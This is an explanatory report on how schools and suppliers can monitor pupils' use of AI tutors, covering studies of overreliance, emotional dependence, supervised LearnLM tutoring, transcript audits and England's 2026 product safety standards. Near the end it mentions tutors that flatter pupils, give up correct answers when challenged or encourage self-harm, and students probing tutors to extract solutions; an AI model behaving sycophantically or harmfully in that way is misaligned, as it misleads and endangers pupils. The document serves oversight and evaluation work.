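Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a more objective test in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies and counted how many remained in the final work of 77 participants, who did a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. People who accepted more of the errors tended to skip the opening instructions, copy and paste often, and keep returning to the chatbot's reply. Some asked a sceptical follow-up question but still accepted the error. One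 weakness is that the researchers set the time limits so that participants would need the chatbot, which probably made everyone copy more.

| Study | Participants | Main result | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 79 college students | F1 of 0.81 for passive requests, 0.76 for passive use of replies | Human labels |
| Barron and colleagues | 480 programming students | 87% agreement on behaviour; AUROC of 0.717 for dependent questions | Expert labels and the type of the next question |
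| Liu and colleagues | 77 participants, average age 22 | Five behaviour patterns linked to overreliance | Planted errors left in the finished work |

None of these results measures what a student could do later without the AI. A detector may agree perfectly with expert labels and still flag many students who go on to pass the exam, because the experts were judging from the log. The older research on gaming came closer to measuring this. The RelianceScope data include tests from before and after the course activity, so researchers could check whether the passive students learned less.

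### Pasted questions, quick copying and silence

The easiest sign of dependence to log is a message that repeats the text of the task. In the Turkish trial's two AI arms, such messages initially made up 38% of opening messages to GPT Base and 31% to GPT Tutor, falling to 26% and 13% by the fourth session. Pasting the question is a reasonable way to start a conversation, so one instance means very little. It is more informative when a pupil keeps doing it and never follows it with an attempt.

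Copying straight after a reply is a stronger sign of dependence, but a chat log alone doesn't record it, so the supplier also needs to record activity in the answer box, including pastes and the seconds since the last reply. A pupil can get round this by retyping the answer, which Jin and colleagues sensibly count as passive too. Pupils who do their homework on paper leave no trace of copying. A paste followed by several minutes of changes may be good work, so the detector should look at what the pupil does after pasting.

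Long passive stretches are the hardest to interpret. Barron and colleagues found that half the intervals between students' questions contained no independent work. When they gave the tutor information about each student's recent behaviour, the share dropped to 21%. This was a preliminary comparison, and students may have learned to type something to get a response. The software also had most trouble when students weren't typing. Its agreement with experts on when a student was thinking about code was only 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A pupil who has stopped typing may be copying from another screen, working on paper, or not working at all.

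### Four weeks of good practice scores

Suppose a fourteen-year-old called Maya uses an AI tutor for algebra, and her teacher gives a 20-question paper quiz every Friday.

| Week | Minutes with tutor | Problems finished | Practice score | First messages that only paste the question | Friday quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 12 | 68% | 15% | 13/20 |
| 2 | 80 | 16 | 79% | 40% | 12/20 |
| 3 | 81 | 27 | 88% | 65% | 10/20 |
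| 4 | 84 | 42 | 93% | 75% | 8/20 |

A typical dashboard shows minutes, problems finished and practice scores. Maya is a success by those measures, since her time is steady, she finishes more than three times as many problems as before, and she now gets nearly everything right. She has no late nights and has triggered no alerts.

The gap between her practice score and her quiz score has grown from 3 points to 53, because her practice score rose by 25 points and her quiz score fell by 25. The class average on the quiz has stayed between 12 and 13, so the quizzes haven't become harder.

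The quiz alone is still weak evidence. Even if a pupil's knowledge hadn't changed, her score would rise or fall by five or more questions about one time in ten. In a class of 30, one or two pupils could have a fall like Maya's through bad luck. A teacher who treated every such fall as a sign of dependence on AI would be wrong quite often.

Her log makes bad luck a less likely explanation for her quiz results. Her time per problem fell from seven minutes to two, while more and more of her conversations began with a pasted question. Both changes were visible in week 2, when her quiz score had dropped by only one mark. They could still have had an innocent explanation then, such as an easier topic or a better understanding of the material. By week 4, a pupil who had become that fluent should have been doing better on the paper quizzes.

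The teacher can settle most of the doubt in ten minutes by picking three problems that Maya solved with the tutor last week and asking her to redo them at her desk without it. If Maya could get each one right 90% of the time, she would fail two or more less than 3% of the time. If she does fail two or more, the teacher could have her write down a first step before she opens the tutor, then check her next quiz.

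If the school sent the supplier the quiz results, the supplier might catch the same pattern sooner, because individual luck averages out across a whole year group.

### When the pupil wants company

Emotional dependence doesn't show up in quiz marks, and the research on it covers mainly adults. In March 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial with 981 adults. They randomly varied whether people used text or voice and what kind of conversation they had. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less.

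But the trial didn't randomise how much time people spent chatting. Loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot, chatting may make them lonelier, or both. A school can still use heavy chatting as a signal, but it shouldn't assume that cutting a pupil's minutes will help.

OpenAI's companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), combined an automated analysis of more than three million conversations with a survey of over 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were rare and concentrated in a small group of heavy users, so averages are a poor way to monitor this kind of use. If two pupils in a year group of 200 each start spending three hours an evening with a chatbot, the group's average rises by less than two minutes.

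Most of the evidence on minors comes from surveys. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that about a third of teenagers who used AI companions had discussed something serious with one instead of a person. This doesn't show dependence by itself, since some of them might otherwise have told nobody.

The two kinds of dependence have opposite warning signs in the time a pupil spends. In China, the sign of cognitive offloading was that homework took too little time, while the concern with emotional dependence is that pupils spend too much. A single limit on minutes would miss cognitive offloading and, in the weeks before an exam, produce many false alarms for emotional dependence. Time spent on conversation unrelated to any task would be a better measure, but the supplier would have to classify what pupils talk about, which raises privacy problems.

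Alerts for night-time use can also be mostly false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 pupils are emotionally dependent, and that 60% of them chat after 11 p.m. at least three nights a week, compared with 10% of the others. An alert for late use would flag 12 dependent pupils and 98 others, so about one alert in nine would be right. The other pupils flagged might have a late shift, a shared computer or an essay due. Late use is more informative if it's new for that pupil and continues through the holidays, when there is no homework to explain it.

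A pupil who can't seem to end a conversation sounds more worrying, and a log can record repeated goodbyes or a return within minutes of leaving. But the product itself may cause this. Rori's growth-mindset chat ended every message with a question, which is good teaching but makes leaving feel slightly rude. Before blaming the pupil, a supplier should check whether goodbyes take longer for everyone after a change to the model or its instructions. The measure also doesn't work for pupils who shut the laptop without saying goodbye.

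For a school, the biggest problem is that all three signals come mostly from chatbots it can't monitor. If a signal does appear, it's better to ask whether the pupil still eats lunch with friends or has dropped out of football than to ask about the chatbot.

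## Teachers and human tutors as detectors

Teachers can see much of what a chat log leaves out, such as whom a pupil eats lunch with. In *Don't Forget the Teachers*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) compared educators' concerns with those of suppliers. Between November 2023 and February 2024, they interviewed 23 educators, about half of them classroom teachers, and one employee from each of six suppliers. Each supplier's product had at least 10,000 active student users.

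All six suppliers were working on faults in the model's output, such as toxic or biased text, privacy violations and false statements. Only two described work on how pupils interact with the product, and both were trying to stop cheating. One supplier, explaining the fear of inappropriate content, said "I only need one student or one teacher to tweet" about it.

Most educators felt able to deal with bad output themselves, as long as they were there when pupils saw it. They were less sure what to do about effects outside the chat. Only educators brought up harm to pupils' social development, extra work for teachers, teachers' loss of control over their classrooms, and a widening gap between rich and poor districts. Educators and suppliers both raised harm to learning, but the suppliers had no agreed way to measure it. The most common approach was user feedback, including the kind of ratings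 that Rori's team had not found useful.

The interviews show what educators worry about, but not that they detect it. Teachers in the Chinese homework study, for example, had trouble seeing the decline. Two educators in Harvey and colleagues' study feared that pupils would tell a chatbot about abuse instead of telling an adult. If that happens, teachers will lose a signal they used to get in person.

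### Tutors who read each message first

The most thorough human check is for someone to read every message before the pupil does. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a seven-week trial of this with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. LearnLM was a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching.

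When pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave 91 of them, chosen at random, a pre-written hint and offered the other 74 a chat with a tutor. For each chat, it also chose at random whether one of 17 qualified teachers wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them and the teacher approved, edited or replaced each draft.

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question right on second try | First question of next unit right |
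|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Supervised LearnLM was about as good as a human tutor at getting pupils past a mistake. Its 5.5-point lead on the next unit may be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Pupils reached that unit on the same day, so the result can't show lasting learning. Because a teacher supervised every message, the trial doesn't show how pupils would do with LearnLM alone.

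The tutors sent 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 74.4%. The trial's headline figure of 76.4% also counts drafts in which the tutors changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. Of the 926 edits and rewrites, 44.3% changed the pace, typically to let a pupil move on after a right answer instead of facing another question. Another 33.6% made a draft clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% adjusted its tone.

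Afterwards, the tutors reviewed the edited drafts and found five factual errors and no harmful content. The trial report gives the errors as 0.1% of all drafts, but the review covered only drafts that a tutor had changed. Any mistakes in approved drafts weren't counted, so 0.1% is a minimum. A second tutor could read 300 randomly chosen approved drafts. By the rule of three, finding no errors would put the error rate among approved drafts below about 1%, which would still allow some 27 errors.

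The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it matters. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor corrected it by changing a single character. The 76.4% therefore includes the correction of a mathematical error among its "minimal" edits.

### The edit rate as a continuous signal

The edit rate is the share of drafts that tutors change, which was 25.6% in this trial. It works as a continuous signal because every draft adds to it, whether or not anyone decides to file a report. If the rate is normally $p$ and tutors review $n$ drafts a week, chance alone will keep nearly all weekly rates within

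$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The tutors in the trial handled about 500 drafts a week. At that volume, the limits are roughly 20% and 31%, so a rate of 35% the week after a model update would warrant an investigation. With 100 drafts, about a day's worth, the upper limit is 39%. These limits are somewhat too narrow, because drafts from the same chat resemble one another and some tutors edit more than others. Comparing each tutor's rate with their own earlier rate would help.

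The overall edit rate can hide rare but serious faults. If tutors had caught 50 factual errors by LearnLM instead of five, the edit rate would have risen by only 1.2 points. A supplier should therefore also count edits by reason. The count for factual errors would have risen from fewer than one a week to about seven, which is much easier to notice.

A falling edit rate is harder to interpret, because the model may have improved or the tutors may have stopped reading closely. The tutors' average comfort with AI rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5 during the trial, and one recalled being disappointed by sessions without AI suggestions. A supplier could insert a few deliberately faulty drafts, which the software would block from reaching pupils, and measure how many the tutors catch.

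Supervision takes a lot of staff time. After the trial, the researchers ran an informal simulation in which six tutors taught and six others played pupils. A tutor working alone could handle about 35 sessions an hour. Supervising LearnLM raised this to 41 and cut the cost of a session from £1.00 to £0.86. The AI accounts for less than half a penny of that £0.86. By these figures, a supervised AI session costs a little less than a human one, but more than 200 times as much as an unsupervised AI session.

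A supplier can get the signal by supervising only a random sample of sessions. A typical session had about eight drafts, so 500 drafts would take about 63 sessions and cost roughly £54 a week, however many pupils the supplier had. Pupils in the other sessions would get no direct protection, but they would benefit if the supplier found and fixed a fault.

### Report buttons, transcripts and nightly audits

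A report button is cheaper still. Oak National Academy, a public body in England that provides free lesson materials, has a version of this for its lesson-planning assistant, Aila. Teachers can email safety concerns to a team of AI specialists, and staff sometimes review examples of use, according to Urquhart (2026), in *Choosing AI for your school?*

A supplier learns of a fault only if somebody sees it, recognises it and reports it. If teachers see 40 of 100 incidents and report half of those, the supplier learns of 20. The interviews by Harvey and colleagues suggest why teachers might not report. Educators dealt with bad output by discussing it with the class, checking material in advance or using the tool less. The study doesn't list telling the supplier among their strategies. When one educator found that an AI tool had failed to generate content about non-white people, they prepared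 questions so that the class could discuss the bias, which may be good teaching but doesn't fix the tool.

Reading transcripts can reveal faults that nobody noticed during the chat. Furfaro and Mosciatti (2025), in *LLteacher*, built transcript reading into the marking of an undergraduate statistics course. Students work through their homework with a chatbot, and the instructor grades the whole conversation, so someone who knows the subject reads every chat. This replaces some ordinary marking. The paper illustrates the system with simulated conversations and doesn't measure how many faults instructors find or how long they take.

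Most schools would find it hard to have teachers review every chat. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, analysed 1,479 chats between 878 pupils and a classroom chatbot that 16 teachers had set up. That is about 92 chats per teacher, or more than four and a half hours of reading at three minutes each. The main problem, which a quick skim would miss, was that 38% of the chats involved less demanding thinking than the teacher had intended. Fewer than 1% went substantially off track.

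Reading transcripts is still necessary even after a chatbot has been tested thoroughly. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, studied 87 university and college educators who built 214 chatbots during a training course. The educators mostly tested ordinary use, and their tests missed 74% of users' adversarial behaviour.

Automatic summaries save time but can leave out important signals. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week pilot of Colleague AI in which teachers rated more than 140 summaries of pupils' chats. They judged half of the summaries faultless on all five criteria, which included accuracy and completeness. But the summaries did not represent pupils' frustration with the AI well, and a related feature tended to describe curious pupils who were testing the chatbot's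 limits as less engaged and in need of help. The teachers in *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) wanted both a summary and a detailed view, which would let them check such a description against the chat. They also raised privacy concerns about this kind of monitoring.

In a nightly audit, a second language model reads the day's chats. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes one for a programming tutor in two undergraduate courses. The tutor's software limits how much help each reply may give and marks a turn as risky if, for example, a student seems to be trying to extract the solution. Each night, a stronger model judges the risky turns again.

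Pisan tested the auditing model on scripted students. At first, it judged that only 54% of the tutor's replies under pressure stayed within the limit, but half of the apparent violations were the auditor's mistakes. It didn't have the course materials that the tutor was citing, so it treated genuine citations as unsupported. The true share of replies within the limit was about 77%. Pisan found the mistake by sorting the rejections by cause, and later had the auditor record a reason each time. A full test of about two dozen turns, including the audit, cost less than a dollar.

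Pisan doesn't describe handing doubtful cases to a person, but a school version should include this step. The auditor could clear the obviously harmless chats and send the doubtful ones to a teacher, with the reason attached. The teacher should also get a few random chats that the auditor cleared, because the audit would otherwise never find the ones it wrongly treated as safe. Messages about self-harm can't wait for the nightly audit and need a separate alert.

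| Channel | What someone or something reads | Delay | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | Every message in supervised chats | None | Tutors' time, about 86p a session | Errors that tutors approve |
| Report button | Whatever users report | Minutes, if staff are on duty | Following up reports | Faults that users don't notice or don't mind |
| Transcript reading | As many chats as teachers have time for | Days | Teachers' time | Problems that take a careful reading to see |
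| Nightly audit | Chats that software marks as risky | Up to a day | Small model fees and time to check flags | Chats wrongly marked as safe |

### What school systems have published

South Australia's education department has published more than most about its chatbot, EdChat. More than 10,000 pupils took part in the trials, and an outside review found that 94% of their interactions concerned school subjects. The department's page doesn't describe the other 6%, where distress or misuse is most likely to appear.

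According to the South Australia Department for Education's *EdChat* page, a school may receive a notification when a message triggers the content filter. The notification goes to the principal unless the principal has delegated the task. If a pupil sends such a message in the evening, the school may not find out until the next school day. The department "does not monitor EdChat use in real time".

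An opposition politician asked the education minister how EdChat monitors harmful behaviour by pupils. The reply, in the Parliament of South Australia's *EdChat Project* (2025), mentions monitoring "24/7 in real-time". This monitoring covers changes to the platform, not what pupils write, so it does not appear to contradict the department's page. The minister described the filters but did not say how many notifications there were or how many were real.

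New South Wales has a similar arrangement. The NSW Department of Education's *NSWEduChat Parental Privacy Notice* tells parents that teachers may be able to review chats and that the filter may pass self-harm concerns to the school. Neither these documents nor Oak's account of Aila reports how many concerns the channels caught. Publishing the yearly number of notifications, and the share that staff judged to be real, would not identify any pupils and would let other schools estimate the workload.

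### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

Two incomplete channels together can give an estimate of how many incidents both missed. Ecologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose that teachers report 20 incidents in a term, a separate audit of the logs finds 30, and 6 appear on both lists. The audit found 6 of the teachers' 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all incidents, then its 30 are 30% of the total, which must be 100. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the lengths of the lists and $m$ for the overlap,

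$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 30}{6} = 100$$

The two lists contain 44 different incidents, so about 56 appear on neither list. This also gives schools a rough estimate of recall, which they can't normally measure. The teachers caught about 20% of all incidents, and the audit caught about 30%.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only six matches. It would have been 150 with four matches and 67 with nine. A standard correction for small numbers lowers it to 92, with an error range of about 46 to 138.

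The more serious problem is that both channels tend to pick up the same obvious cases. Suppose there are 100 incidents, 20 obvious and 80 subtle.

| | Obvious (20) | Subtle (80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers report | 12 (60%) | 8 (10%) | 20 |
| Audit finds | 18 (90%) | 12 (15%) | 30 |
| Expected on both lists | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |

The lists are as long as before, but now 12 incidents appear on both, so the estimate is $20 \times 30 / 12 = 50$. The school would believe it had missed 12 incidents when it had missed 62. Estimating the two groups separately would give the correct total of 100 in this example, but in practice a single match among the subtle cases is far too little to rely on.

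The estimate will instead be too high if the two channels catch different kinds of incident. If teachers mostly catch what happens in lessons and the audit mostly catches what happens at home, for example, few cases will appear on both lists. The estimate may also miss incidents that neither channel could detect, such as a pupil quietly giving up on friends.

False alarms also distort the estimate. If half of the audit's 30 findings were mistakes, as in Pisan's first audit, but the six matches were real, the estimate would fall to $20 \times 15 / 6 = 50$. Someone therefore has to check both lists before comparing them. The auditors also mustn't see the teachers' reports in advance, because knowing where to look would inflate the overlap.

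### Workload, ignored alerts and little-used tutors

All of these channels take time, and teachers already feel that AI takes too much of theirs. In the interviews by Harvey and colleagues, 17 of the 23 educators mentioned, without being asked, the work of researching and vetting AI tools. None of the suppliers raised teachers' workload, and neither group described a way to reduce it. The Colleague AI pilot recruited 25 teachers and paid them, but four withdrew at the start, citing lack of time. The pilot asked for five to ten hours a week, though this included lesson planning and meetings.

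The evidence on alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alerts after too many false ones, is less direct. Officials in Lawrence, Kansas, dismissed almost two-thirds of Gaggle's alerts, and teachers in Singapore said that false alarms would reduce their trust in a system. Fatigue is likely under those conditions, but neither example shows that staff stopped reading alerts. A school could check by recording what share of alerts staff open within a day. If a detector catches 80% of real cases and staff open 95% of its alerts promptly, 76% of cases get a prompt response. If staff later open only 60% of alerts from the same detector promptly, that falls to 48%.

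Low use makes all the counts harder to interpret, because a tutor that few pupils open will produce few reports even if it is badly flawed. Susanna Loeb, who directs a tutoring research centre at Stanford, describes the take-up of AI tutors as "very low" in Stanford SCALE's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*. Suppliers should therefore give incidents per 1,000 chats. If reports fall from 20 to 10 while chats fall from 10,000 to 4,000, the rate has risen from 2 to 2.5 per 1,000.

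Teachers' ability to spot a chatbot's bad replies also depends on whether they use it themselves. Everingham's *AI-driven EdChat goes statewide in SA schools* reports that just over 40% of pupils and 36% of educators used EdChat at least once in the period that the chatbot's reviewers studied. The South Australia Department for Education's *EdChat insights report appendices* date the data to the year from July 2023, so use has probably grown since. But at that time, nearly two-thirds of the educators had never tried EdChat and would have had little idea what a normal reply looked like.

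## England's product safety standards and the signals they require

England's Department for Education has published a list of signals that any AI product for schools should detect, whereas South Australia and New South Wales have described how their own chatbots pass concerns to schools. The list covers cognitive offloading, emotional dependence, distress and harmful content, but suppliers decide how to measure them.

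### From expectations to standards

The Department for Education published the first version, *Generative AI* (2025), in January 2025 as a set of "product safety expectations". These already included logging prompts and replies, and alerting staff to harmful content and possible safeguarding disclosures. They didn't mention offloading, emotional dependence or night-time use.

On 19 January 2026 the department renamed the expectations "standards" and added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Chantler-Hicks reports in *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'* that Bridget Phillipson, who announced the update as education secretary, wanted "to get ahead of emerging harms". The new version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, also requires a supplier to obtain and confirm the safeguarding lead's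 contact details before it activates the product. This rule is useful because even an accurate alert won't help if it goes to someone who has left the school.

The department's standards are mainly for companies that make or sell school products, all of which count as suppliers here. Some standards depend on the developer of the underlying model, but the supplier is responsible for making sure the developer meets them.

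The education minister Olivia Bailey has described the standards' legal force in different ways. In *Schools*, a written answer from January, Bailey (2026) called them safeguards that AI developers "must meet". In June, she told Parliament that they "set clear expectations". The June description is more accurate, because the Department for Education labels the document "Guidance", Chantler-Hicks calls the standards non-statutory, and the text sets no penalty for ignoring them.

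The standards refer to some binding laws, including those on data protection and equality. The Online Safety Act covers generative AI services that let users share content with one another or search live websites, so a self-contained maths tutor may fall outside it. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs in 2026 that the government had also taken powers over unregulated chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act. A school could bind its supplier to the standards by writing them into the contract, but it would then have to settle the details the department left open.

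### What a product should record and report

These are the main monitoring requirements in the January 2026 text:

| What the product should record or detect | Who should receive it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Kept in the product's log | "recording input prompts and responses" |
| Harmful content, including blocked attempts | Supervising staff; the pupil gets an explanation | "searches for, or access to, harmful or inappropriate content" |
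| Possible disclosures | Supervising staff; high-risk alerts go to the safeguarding lead | "disclosures that indicate a possible safeguarding issue" |
| Cognitive offloading | Teachers, in regular reports | "the rate of requests" and the amount "delivered" |
| Emotional engagement | Teachers; worrying patterns go to the safeguarding lead | "the level of personal and emotional engagement by each user" |
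| Session length | Teachers, in a dashboard or report | "the duration of usage by each individual learner" |
| Night-time use | Depends on severity; may go to the safeguarding lead | "night-time usage spikes" |
| Unwillingness to stop | Depends on severity; may go to the safeguarding lead | "repeated refusal to end sessions" |

The last two rows come from a list of seven signs of distress. When a product detects one, it can point the pupil to support or alert the safeguarding lead. The standards also list "reluctance to end sessions" as a possible sign of emotional dependence, so when a pupil won't log off, the supplier has to decide whether the problem is distress or dependence.

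Another standard makes this signal harder to measure, because it says products should have a time limit that ends the session automatically and that only a teacher or administrator can lift. With a 30-minute limit, a pupil who would have stayed for three hours looks the same as one who would have stayed for 31 minutes. The supplier would need to count attempts to continue after the limit.

### What counts as one request for the answer

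The department gives examples of offloading: clicking a button to reveal a full solution, pasting text into an answer box, accepting a long auto-complete suggestion, and using a "complete this for me" option. Software can easily log all of these. A pupil who types "just tell me" is also asking the tutor to do the work, but the supplier needs a language model or a list of phrases to recognise such requests.

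Suppose a pupil does ten problems in one evening and produces 40 log entries, counting every message, click and paste. On the first problem she types a request for the answer three times, gets a hint each time and then solves it. On the next four she clicks the button for the full solution. On the sixth she pastes in an answer from elsewhere, and she does the last four without asking. Two suppliers could summarise her evening like this:

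| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit for requests | Each log entry | Each problem |
| Rate of requests | 8 of 40, or 20% | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| What counts as delivered | Full solutions shown | Full solutions shown and answers pasted |
| Amount delivered | 4 of 10, or 40% | 5 of 10, or 50% |

Both products follow the standards, but B reports a request rate three times as high as A's for the same pupil. A school that switched from A to B would think its pupils had become much lazier.

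Another problem is that the department lists pasting as an example of offloading, but a pupil who drafts an essay in a word processor and pastes it into the answer box has done the work herself. The reporting period also matters. If a pupil's rate rises from 15% to 75% over four weeks, weekly reports show the rise, while a monthly report gives one unremarkable figure in between.

A strict tutor can also look worse than a lenient one. If it answers each request with a hint, the pupil may ask three times per problem, while a pupil whose tutor gives in immediately asks only once. The department sensibly asks for the number of answers given as well as the rate of requests, so the strict tutor's record would show many requests and few answers. Neither number shows whether the pupil has learned less. The Turkish trial found that measuring this requires a test without the tutor.

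Schools will probably want to compare products on offloading, because the subject worries senior officials. Sir Ian Bauckham, head of the exams regulator Ofqual, has called outsourcing students' thinking to AI an "assault" on human potential, according to Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026). Without a common definition of offloading, differences between products would mostly reflect how each supplier counts it.

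### How to measure a night-time spike

A spike is an increase over some earlier level, so the supplier needs a rule such as

$$\frac{x}{b} > k$$

where $x$ is the pupil's night-time use in the current period, $b$ is the pupil's average over equal periods in the past, and $k$ is the increase that counts as a spike. The supplier also has to decide when night begins and whether to count minutes, messages or sessions. The standards specify none of this.

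Suppose a pupil normally spends 5 minutes a night with the tutor after 10 p.m. One week she spends 40 minutes on the Tuesday before a test and the usual 5 on each of the other six nights. Two suppliers both set $k$ at 3. One compares single nights, finds an eightfold increase and records a spike. The other compares whole weeks, finds that her total has only doubled from 35 minutes to 70, and does not record one.

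The weekly rule avoids a false alarm about revision here, but it would also miss a pupil who spent one terrible night talking to the tutor and then went back to normal.

Both rules would miss a gradual increase. If a pupil's use grows by half each week, it rises from 5 minutes a night to 57 in six weeks. But it never reaches three times the average for the previous four weeks, because that average rises too. A supplier could catch this by adding a fixed limit, such as 30 minutes a night for two weeks.

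The ratio also fails when a pupil has no earlier night-time use, because $b$ is then zero and a single message at 3 a.m. counts as an infinite increase. Ignoring very short sessions would fix this, but a short message at 3 a.m. from a pupil who has never been online at that hour may be the one that most needs an adult's attention.

A better rule might subtract the average change in the rest of the class, so that no pupil stands out when everyone is up late before a mock exam. This would remove many false alarms, provided the whole class uses the same tutor and is large enough to give a stable average.

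### When to tell the safeguarding lead

Some of the seven signs of distress are much stronger evidence than others. A mention of suicide should reach an adult even without any other sign. "References to mental health conditions, such as depression" will also appear in psychology coursework, and a crude detector might flag an essay on the Great Depression.

Suppose that a school has 1,000 pupils, of whom 10 are in distress. In a given week, each of the seven signs appears for 30% of the pupils in distress and, by mistake or coincidence, for 1% of the others. Suppose also that the signs are independent of one another. For a pupil with probability $q$ of showing each sign,

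$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-q)^7$$

$$P(\text{at least two}) = 1-(1-q)^7-7q(1-q)^6$$

One supplier alerts the safeguarding lead after any one sign, and another waits for two.

| Rule | True alerts a week | False alerts a week | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sign | 9.2 | 67 | 12% | 92% |
| Any two signs | 6.7 | 2 | 77% | 67% |

The two products use identical detectors, and neither rule conflicts with the standards, because the supplier can respond to a single sign by pointing the pupil to support. But one safeguarding lead gets about 76 alerts a week and the other about nine. The second lead's product misses a third of her pupils who are in distress, yet she might conclude from the lower count that her pupils were doing much better.

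The gap would be smaller in practice because the signs aren't independent. Late nights and gloomy messages occur together during exam season, so the two-sign rule would produce more than two false alerts. Most suppliers would probably do best to combine the rules, alerting a person at once about any mention of suicide and waiting for further evidence before acting on a late night.

Suppliers and schools also have to agree how fast alerts arrive, because the standards say only that high-risk alerts should come "within an agreed timescale". One school might agree on alerts within 15 minutes at any hour, and another on alerts by the next working day, which means Monday for a message sent on Friday evening.

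### Every pupil's feelings, and as little data as possible

The standards call for a report on the level and nature of every pupil's engagement. The product should show teachers how personal and emotional a pupil's exchanges are "without directly disclosing the content". It should store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding.

These aims are compatible in principle. A supplier could classify each message, keep a count for each category and delete the text soon afterwards. But the standards also require a log of prompts and replies, and they don't specify how long to keep it. Deleting the text early protects pupils if the log leaks, as Gaggle's did in Vancouver, but it also means nobody can check why a pupil's score was high or whether the classifier was right.

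The categories can reveal what a pupil wrote. If a teacher reads that a boy sent 14 messages about sexuality last month, hiding the messages does little to protect his privacy. A vague label such as "elevated" protects him better, but it gives the teacher no idea what to do. The best compromise may be to show the teacher very little and let only the safeguarding lead see the category and, if necessary, the messages.

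The content of a lesson can also distort the scores. If pupils write about their parents in a French exercise, a whole class might appear to have become emotionally attached to the tutor. To correct for this, the product needs a record of the task, which usually means storing more data.

Two other standards limit how a supplier can improve its detectors. The supplier shouldn't use the information it collects on pupils' emotional engagement for any other purpose, and it shouldn't use pupils' original work for product development without permission. For a child, that permission has to come from a parent or guardian. These are good protections, but a supplier may need many parents to agree before it can train a distress detector on real messages. Otherwise it has to rely on messages adults have invented.

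### Detailed reports without extra work

Staff also have to read these reports. A secondary teacher with six classes of 30 would need half an hour a week to spend ten seconds on each pupil's entry. A safeguarding lead would need nearly three hours a week to do the same for a school of 1,000.

The department's condition that reports don't "add too much burden" on staff comes from the 2025 version of the standards and applies to reports about prohibited content, which concern few pupils. The newer requirement for reports on every pupil has no such condition.

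The standards call for products to highlight concerning cases, so a teacher could read about five pupils instead of 180. But the selection would depend on the supplier's threshold, and the teacher might never look at a pupil who fell below it. As with a nightly audit, checking a few randomly chosen entries each week would help to show whether the threshold was too high.

### Missing thresholds, error rates and reporting routes

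The January 2026 text sets no numerical threshold for any of these signals and no maximum session length. The closest it comes to a threshold is defining a long auto-complete suggestion as one of "more than a few words".

The department has reasons not to set precise thresholds. The 2025 version of the standards stated that it focused on outcomes and did not prescribe methods. A time limit suitable for a seven-year-old would be unreasonable for a sixth-former revising for A-levels, and there is too little research on these signals to justify precise figures. The department could still require each supplier to disclose its own thresholds.

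Suppliers do not have to publish error rates. They should analyse performance metrics, support any claims with "robust and transparent evidence", and publish a mental-health crisis protocol and a child-development impact plan. The plan should include outcome measures, so a supplier might choose to report the precision of its alerts there. But a supplier that makes no claims about accuracy does not have to disclose it.

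The department bans sycophancy, giving "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" as an example, but does not ask suppliers to measure it regularly. A supplier could meet every reporting requirement without noticing that an update had made its tutor accept more wrong answers. The standards do require sufficient testing of each new version before release, and a supplier could include a flip rate in those tests, measuring how often the tutor abandons a correct answer when a student disagrees.

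When something goes wrong, the school can use the supplier's formal complaints mechanism, which should explain how to escalate safety issues and resolve them quickly. The standards don't require the supplier to report the incident to the developer, and they name no national body that collects such incidents. They do mention the legal right to complain to a supervisory authority about the use of personal data. A parent can therefore complain to a national body about a leaked chat log, but the standards offer no equivalent for complaints about a tutor that encouraged self-harm.

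The department could help schools compare products without choosing any thresholds itself. It could write logs for 200 invented pupils, some in distress and some merely revising late, and ask every supplier to process them and publish the results. Schools would then see, for example, that product A reports 20% of the pupils and product B reports 60%, and which of the distressed pupils each product missed. As with planted questions, the department would have to keep part of the set secret.

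### Tutoring plans and a minister's warning

These details will matter more if the government's tutoring plans go ahead. The department announced that it would trial AI tutoring tools in schools in 2026. According to *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026), the scheme could reach up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils in years 9 and 10 (ages 13 to 15) within two years. At that scale, with the invented rates above, the one-sign rule would produce about 30,000 false alerts a week and the two-sign rule about 900.

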